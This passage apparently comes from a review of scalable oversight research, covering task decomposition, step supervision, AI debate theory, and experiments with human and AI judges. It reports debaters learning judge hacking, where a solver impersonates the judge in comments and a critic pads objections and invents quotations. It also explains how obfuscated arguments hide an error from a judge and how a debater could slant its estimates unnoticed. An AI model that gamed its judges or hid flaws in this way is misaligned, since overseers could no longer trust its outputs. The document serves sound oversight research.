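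The experiment also did not show that more splitting helps, because a simpler version did about as well. In that version, judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims. Under the rule that worked best for it, this version accepted nine true claims and two false ones.

Some failures resembled the one at the bridge. In one, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear that they were adults and mentioned that one had graduated from college, but no short quotation was enough to show this.

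Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both could be true even if the claim was false, and in fact the reviewer valued the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap between the subclaims and the claim. The person arguing against the claim couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

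### Splitting with a modern model

More recently, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model do the splitting. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence. Human participants answered the subtasks on which it was least confident, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The 59 participants were not experts. The researchers used questions on which the model had been unsure, and counted the majority answer for each:

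| Type of question | Number | Correct, people unaided | Correct, with subtasks | Correct, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Comprehension of long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
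| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting the questions made people slightly worse overall, though the numbers in each row are small. The improvement on long texts is weak evidence about human judgment, because people answered only 0.5% of those subtasks and the final score matched the model's own. Fact lookup is a better example of a task that splits well. People answered almost half of those subtasks, and the combined answers beat both the unaided people and the model, though only by a few questions.

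The result on suspicious behaviour is the most worrying for overseers. Participants had to judge whether an assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, for example by trying to get the user to click a dangerous link. Guessing yes or no would have got about half of them right, but the combined answers were all wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split up the topic of each conversation. If the user had asked about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening, and none covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which people reading the whole conversation knew they had to judge.

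A better instruction might have preserved the original question, and Xu and colleagues tried only one way of splitting. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) discusses this failure and treats two problems as open: which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the original question when they do.

### What to show each judge

Even a well-chosen step can mislead a judge who sees the wrong material with it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. So judge 4 should probably see the borehole results without the model's opinion of them.

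In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups researched the claims in long GPT-4 answers, and one group also had GPT-4's advice on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is not easy to give useful help to people who know a system is usually, but not always, correct.

Criticism from other people seems to help more. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, people working alone were right 66% of the time. People who read and criticised two such answers before giving their own were right 83% of the time, and people who then judged two of those critiques were right 91% of the time. A further round of criticism raised this to 94%.

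Part of the improvement comes from pooling more people's work. A majority vote among five independent answers takes about as much effort as the second round of criticism, and it was right 82% of the time, so the criticism itself added about nine points. In a harder mathematics test, a model wrote the answers and the critiques. People scored 44% alone, 69% after reading its answers, 70% after reading its critiques and 66% after another round, so nearly all the benefit came from reading the answers.

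Criticism also depends on someone finding the fault. In a separate test without people, a small model that criticised pairs of wrong answers reached the right answer only about 1% of the time. Wen and colleagues consider their method closer to debate than to decomposition, because it follows one line of objections instead of examining every branch.

### Step-by-step supervision

Developers can also use judgments of single steps to train a model. In process supervision, the model receives feedback on each step of its reasoning, either as well as or instead of feedback on its final answer. Ought contrasts such systems with "outcome-based" ones, which developers train on final results alone. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) traces process supervision to research in 2022 and 2023, and states that labels on steps often reveal errors that a final answer hides. The 24 physics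 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found to have right answers but false steps contain such errors.

For *ToolComp* (2025), a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as search, people marked each step as correct or incorrect. When a step was incorrect, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version. Unlike Ought's participants, people who label steps this way see the earlier steps, so they may notice if a word has changed meaning. However, this requires someone to read the whole solution.

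Judging an argument step by step takes a lot of skilled work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians labelled the steps of leading models' solutions to difficult problems, with three rounds of review and more than 500 hours of labour. They found that models usually start correctly and go wrong after a few steps. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people independently looked for the first wrong step in each solution to a science or logic problem. The researchers dropped solutions on which no two of them could agree after further checks, and discarded about 15% of the data overall. This makes the test cleaner, but an overseer can't drop an argument just because its steps are hard to judge.

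Bowkis and colleagues expect many steps in AI safety research to be open to dispute. For example, experts could disagree about how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Splitting the argument is still worthwhile if each step is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that is true.

### Knowledge that did not come from steps

Even if people judged every step perfectly, the method would still need an argument that can be split into steps. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran early experiments on debate, distinguish two broad ways of knowing something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation. The other is to learn a pattern from data and apply it to new cases. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident in a conclusion reached either way, but often can't write down an argument that would give a layperson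 the same confidence.

An experienced doctor may look at a patient and suspect a serious infection before any test comes back. If asked why, the doctor might mention pale skin and fast breathing, but many patients with minor illnesses have both. The doctor's confidence comes from having seen thousands of patients and learned what happened to them. That experience has adjusted how much weight the doctor gives each sign, and the doctor may be unable to explain the weighting.

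A calculation shows why a tree doesn't help. Suppose a judgment draws on 1,000 independent signs, each of which multiplies or divides the odds of infection by 1.01. If 600 signs point towards infection and 400 away from it, together they multiply the odds by 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. Starting from even odds, the probability of infection rises to 88%. A tree for this judgment would have 1,000 branches, each containing a claim like "this shade of skin raises the odds by 1%", which no judge could confirm by thinking about it. A single sign moves the probability from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting so small an effect would take records of a great many patients.

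A chess grandmaster who dislikes a move can sometimes show the sequence that refutes it, and other players can check that sequence move by move. At other times the grandmaster knows only that positions like this one tend to go badly. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned them in much the same way, from examples and without definitions.

A neural network gets much of its ability from patterns in data, so it may have no tree of steps to show either. If asked for one, it may construct an argument that it didn't use to reach its conclusion. Iterated amplification trains a model on trees, but it doesn't prevent this. Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model answers directly and may have learned to treat the problem as a whole. If a model does produce a tree, the tree may contain a false step that nobody can feasibly find.

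### Judging what a system has learned

If people can't check a verdict step by step, they might instead check what the system learned from its data. Christiano proposed a way of doing this in 2020, under the name "learning the prior". A model searches for a set of notes, written in ordinary language, that would help a person make good predictions. The best notes are those with the highest value of

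log P(notes) + Σ log P(answerᵢ given caseᵢ and the notes).

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. The second adds up how well a person using the notes would predict the known answer in each past case. As in Bayes's rule, implausible notes can score highest only if they help people predict much better. People, or a model trained to imitate them, then use the highest-scoring notes to judge new cases.

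Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumonia in X-rays. Its staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, so pictures from that machine show pneumonia more often. An ordinary network could learn to treat the portable machine as a sign of pneumonia, and would keep doing so at a clinic that uses portable machines for everyone. With Christiano's method, the notes might include "pictures from the portable machine are more likely to show pneumonia". A doctor could accept this for the hospital and reject it for the clinic. That objection would correct every verdict that depended on the note, whereas someone disputing the network's verdicts would have to challenge them one by one.

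The method needs notes that people can understand and use. Notes on what a network has learned could fill millions of pages, so people might have to split them up or hold debates about them. Some of what the network learned may involve concepts that have no name. Notes listing the 1,000 weak signs of infection would leave the doctor with 1,000 claims, each too small to assess from experience.

Developers could instead train a system on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that it does equally well on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure directly whether this has worked, because people would have to judge answers they can't judge reliably. They suggest experimenting with questions whose answers experts can judge but laypeople can't. Laypeople would oversee the system, and experts would then check how often it had misled the laypeople.

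## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Laypeople who oversee an AI system on expert questions can't find most of its mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system look for them. In their protocol, called debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one won. Developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training, so both systems would learn to win. The proposal assumes lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the easiest way to win is to defend the right answer.

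Debate could make an AI's argument contestable even when the human judge can't follow it. A judge who can't read a million-line argument can still confirm a fault in one line once a critic points to it. In a debate, the critic is as capable as the arguer and has a reason to look for faults, because finding one is how it wins.

### From a large code change to one version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system, the coder, has written a large and complicated change to a program. A second system, the reviewer, looks for mistakes in it. At one point the program calls a library, a package of code that other people wrote.

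| Debater | Claim | What the two now disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | The change is correct. | The whole change |
| Reviewer | One function returns the wrong value for a certain input. | One function and one input |
| Coder | It returns the right value, as a step-by-step trace shows. | The steps of the trace |
| Reviewer | One step calls a library function that does not behave as the trace assumes. | The behaviour of one library function |
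| Coder | The library's documentation describes that behaviour. | Whether the documentation applies |
| Reviewer | The live system runs a different version of the library. | One version number |

The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the change. If the reviewer is right, the coder's defence of the disputed step fails. If the coder is right, this objection fails, but as with any review, the change could still contain a mistake the reviewer missed.

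Debate takes much less human work than having people judge every part of an argument. Suppose each claim in an argument rests on ten others, and the argument is six levels deep. People dividing up the work would have to judge a million claims at the lowest level, while a debate follows one branch down to a single claim. The opponent also sees the whole argument, so it could point out the double meaning of "load" that four separate judges missed in the case for the bridge.

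### How little the judge has to check

Suppose Alice claims that a computer's memory will be in a certain state after about a trillion steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice must give the full state of the memory at the halfway point. If her claim about the end is false, her account of the first half or the second half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then gives the state in the middle of it, and they keep halving in this way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's claim is true and she answers honestly, both halves are correct every time, so Bob loses whichever he picks.

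*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches this argument for a theorem that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The limit on memory matters because the judge must be able to read a state.

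The 2026 paper also works out how much the judge must read. It describes a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits (zeros or ones) into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice claims that the final output is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1 and a claimed output of 0, Alice loses.

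In a circuit with *s* gates, a gate's number takes log₂ *s* bits to write, so the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. For a trillion gates that is 40 + 3 = 43. If Alice's final output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to point to. Someone who checked gates at random would almost never find a single fault among a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that there is little room for improvement. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

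Real debaters have limited computing power. Alice may not know the state halfway through a trillion steps, and Bob may be unable to find the faulty gate. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more.

This protocol covers fewer problems, and it requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to avoid that requirement and to handle arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

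One version of doubly-efficient debate allows for people answering the same question differently on different occasions. A debater states the probability of a "yes", and the opponent can challenge that figure. The judge then collects fresh answers and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a form of this protocol in which settling one challenge takes about 20 million answers, even in the simplest case. Nobody could run the protocol as written with people, though proofs often use far larger numbers than practice would need.

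### What the theory assumes about the judge

Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If a person judges the last disputed claim wrongly, the theory has no separate standard for identifying the mistake. The 43-bit result also assumes that the judge never misreads the disputed gate.

Even rare mistakes by the judge could be serious, because the debaters influence which claim the judge checks. Suppose a judge gets one claim in a thousand wrong. An argument with a million steps then contains about a thousand that the judge would get wrong, and a debater who can predict them may be able to steer the dispute to one. The judge could therefore reach the wrong verdict in most debates, rather than in the 0.1% expected if the claim were chosen at random.

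Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that the earlier theorems show only that the right answer can win a debate, not that a model in training will discover that answer or the argument that wins. The theorems also assume that the debaters know exactly what the judge accepts, but debaters who knew that would already know the right answers.

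In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters know only a range of possible judges and must work out from the verdicts which one they face. In some cases, competing debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that reveal the most about the judge's standards, rather than choosing arguments to win as competing debaters do.

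Wrong verdicts in debate can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels in ordinary machine learning. A learner there can eventually bring its error rate down to about the rate of wrong labels. In debate, if a learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, then *k* wrong verdicts can cause it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that debate training will usually fail.

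Lechner and colleagues also doubt that PSPACE is the right measure of what AI systems can do better than people. They expect the advantage to come mainly from facts a system has learned about the world. A doctor who has learned a thousand weak signs of infection has that kind of advantage, and may have no chain of reasoning for an opponent to attack.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and decided they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants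 chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The consultant defended the false statement half the time.

| What participants did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Heard from one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
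| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and the last two rows were statistically significant. The researchers calculated the votes from answers that participants had already given, not from separate experiments.

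The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement could be a return towards 50%. Its final score was about nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could explain with groups of this size. But the people who read a debate and then discussed it with others also improved, from 52% to 63%, after reading it and before any discussion, and the discussion added nothing further. Together these results make a benefit of roughly ten points believable.

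A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is wrong on more than four questions in ten. An overseer could do better by acting only on confident verdicts. People who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Confidence was less useful after consultancy, which made people surer without making them more accurate.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The questions were mostly about single facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning, where debate is supposed to narrow a dispute step by step.

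### AI systems as judges

Developers need far more verdicts for training than people can give, so they would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues had several older or smaller models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack.

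Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view during discussion, whether or not it was right. When panels of seven judges were drawn from different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

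Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks where the judge had all the relevant information but might be unable to check it. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. Consultancy used the same setup without the critic.

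They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions and has a maximum of 100 points:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
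| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (may be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (may be chance) |

Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked what it said. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Those judges checked much less when a critic was present and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself, much as Goldman's listener judges by who seems to be winning the exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a judge.

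Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These experiments therefore support independent review more than the gradual narrowing the theory describes. The critic was also free to agree with the solver, which makes the exchange less of a contest than the one Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed.

### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

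During training, debaters can adapt to a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges with no special preparation are easy to exploit even on school mathematics problems.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured how debate affects reward hacking. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and didn't change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

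When the solver worked without an opponent, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also learned to declare problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

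In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

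More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. On questions without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. With no limit on length, the critic learned to write very long objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think current debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They solved the problem here by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

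The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it often quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the standard judge.

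In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to train a critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An opponent can recognise that an argument is wrong and still fail to win the debate.

These results cover only mathematics, and the judge was deciding whether the final answer was correct. A solution that reached the right answer through a false step, like the 24 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found, would therefore deserve to win. If a critic exposed the false step, the judge would still have to work out the answer independently. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

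Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied judge hacking without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and selected those that a weaker judge favoured most. On ten programming questions, stronger selection made the solutions more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed that effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on these questions but reduced it on formal mathematics.

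Also selecting the most persuasive critiques had no clear benefit over using ordinary ones. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selection can't reproduce everything a model might learn in training. If the finding holds up, developers may get much of the benefit of debate from a fixed critic, without training one to win.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

In the first experiments, Irving, Christiano and Amodei had debaters reveal parts of an image to a judge who could see only a little of it. This helped the judge identify the image.

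Researchers then turned to questions about long passages of text. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read the whole passage, but the judge could read only the parts they showed. People judged more accurately after debates between skilled humans than after consultancy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 brought no such benefit. Many mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

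The 2023 paper compares debate with a trial, where each lawyer tries to win by any permitted means. American prosecutors often have more resources than defendants, which can distort the outcome. A debate between two copies of one model avoids that imbalance, although one side may still have the harder case to explain.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the passage from judges and found that more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. When people reached the wrong verdict in a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In consultancy, judges sometimes believed a consultant who argued for the wrong answer and offered no plausible evidence. They also couldn't tell whether contrary evidence was missing because none existed or because the consultant was hiding it.

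*Confirmation bias* describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Gullible judges may explain part of that effect. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk by Julian Michael, an early AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and again let debaters choose what to reveal from a hidden text. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

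Testing debate by hiding a text from the judge may overstate how much debate helps with arguments the judge cannot follow. In such a test, a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge only has to read. A judge given a million-line argument can already see all of it and needs help assessing it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks without a hidden text, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on those tasks. The researchers examined 12 logic problems that their best AI judge got wrong after a debate, and found that the judge had made a logical error of its own in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it.

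### What else the judge comes to believe

Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. Many different sets of true facts would establish this, so a debater that also wanted the judge to blame the maintenance crew could choose the facts that suggest neglect. The opponent gains nothing by correcting that impression, since the cause of the damage doesn't affect whether the bridge is safe.

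Holland and colleagues prove that, in a version of doubly-efficient debate, a debater can convey a great deal about a question that nobody asked it to address. It can do this over many rounds by slanting each of its estimates by too little for the opponent to challenge successfully.

The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge a pattern of estimates as well as a single one. Averaging over many rounds tends to cancel out random errors but not a consistent slant. With 100 rounds, the judge can detect a slant about a tenth as large as the smallest one visible in a single round. The judge has to do more work, and the proof covers only this way of slanting a debate.

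The remedy also needs a correct value to compare each estimate with, and there is no correct value for deciding which true facts about a bridge a debater should mention first. A city could limit the damage by using the debate only to decide whether to close the bridge. Before blaming anyone, it could hold a separate debate with an opponent who gains by defending the maintenance crew.

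## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The debate about a large code change could end at a single version number because the reviewer knew where to look. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time, even though both know it is there. The honest debater can say only that the argument has an error somewhere.

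### Hiding an error in a factoring problem

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can show that a number has factors without finding them. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation does not reveal the factors 3 and 5. More reliable tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors.

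Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two claims:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

The dishonest debater picks X so that each claim seems equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows from a test that at least one claim is false. But a debater who could reliably identify a false claim could also factor the number, by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges until one candidate was left.

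The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges. After roughly a thousand splits, the debate reaches a single number, and the judge can check by division whether it is a factor. An honest debater who has guessed which half to challenge each time will almost certainly arrive at a number that is not a factor. The dishonest debater wins because the judge finds their claim about that number to be right.

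The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE doesn't rule out flaws that neither debater can find, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Decomposition has the same weakness. In iterated amplification, copies of a model answer the subquestions, and no copy knows where the factors are. If the search is split into a million ranges, a copy can reasonably answer "this range probably contains no factor" for each one, but a person who combined the answers into "there are no factors" would be wrong.

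### Why the physics debates were worse

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that the number is prime.

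The researchers found no such clue when people debated physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer.

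Suppose a debater wants to argue that an unsafe bridge is safe. The debater could claim that the wind at the site never exceeds 150 kilometres an hour, and that the bridge is safe in winds up to that speed. At least one of these claims must be false, but someone who doesn't know the wind speeds can't tell which. The debater then supports each claim with two more, chosen in the same way. After ten rounds there could be 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

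Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments often have both. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect why the debater believes the conclusion, and the second is that it is so long that a single error could ruin it. An expert who reached an answer by instinct, for example, has to construct a longer argument for a layperson, and that argument may also depend on every step being right.

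For comparison, they wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, with one side near 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which is probably too much to expect.

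The judge therefore faces nearly the same situation whether the argument is good or bad:

| | Correct argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its defender's position | An error is too unlikely to matter | An error is too unlikely to matter |
| Its opponent's position | There is an error somewhere, but nobody can say where | There is an error somewhere, but nobody can say where |
| Result of checking one step | Always correct | Almost always correct |

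If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random will miss the false one nine times out of ten. The judge could accept every argument in which nobody can point to a fault, but would then accept obfuscated arguments. Rejecting an argument whenever the opponent alleges a hidden fault would mean rejecting correct ones too. Neither rule makes the argument contestable, because whether the objection succeeds doesn't depend on whether the argument is right.

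Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose any fault that mattered. The argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

One possible remedy is to test whether the dishonest debater could know what it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the honest debater set related problems whose answers it already knows. In the factoring debate, it could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask whether the product has a factor below some number. If the dishonest debater can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt its claims about RSA-2048. This approach works only if the honest debater can create problems that resemble the disputed ones.

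### How prover–estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took a different approach and changed who has to find the fault. In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into parts.
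3. Bob assigns probabilities to the parts. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having got it wrong.
4. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that part.
5. When the parts are simple enough, a person judges the one Alice has picked. Alice gains or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict, depending on whether she called the direction correctly.

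Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives an opening reward, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. The stakes rise each round.

To see how this deals with an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one range contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0%. He gives each of Alice's 100 claims a probability of 99%. His estimates are consistent, because he is certain that exactly one of the 100 claims is false. Alice gains nothing in step 3, and she must now pick a range and say how Bob's 99% is wrong:

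| What Alice says about the 99% | Her points if the range has no factor (99% of the time) | Her points if it has one (1% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice can't expect to gain anything, whatever she says. She also gets no opening reward, because Bob assigned her answer zero probability of being right. She would have received that reward if she had admitted that the number was not prime. Training would therefore push her towards the truth, even though Bob never found the factor.

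If Alice knew which range contained the factor, she could pick it, say that 99% is too high and gain 0.99 points. Bob's estimates must therefore reflect everything that Alice knows. In the theory, Bob can consult copies of Alice when he makes his estimates. A separate, weaker model in Bob's place might not be able to defend itself.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness and completeness. In their results, *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ (rho) limits how delicate an argument may be.

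For soundness, they show that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1),

plus a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn little more than 60% of what she would earn by always being right.

The proof starts with Bob giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could profit by betting against his estimates, the proof adjusts them to remove that profit. Each adjustment tends to bring the estimates closer to the truth, so the proof needs only a limited number of adjustments. Bob's resulting strategy takes more computation than Alice's, but not enormously more if each claim has few parts. Some of the computation grows as 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts. 2³ᑫ is 64 for two parts and over a billion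 for ten.

Nobody could make these adjustments, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but not that training will find it. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still gain by lying on a particular one.

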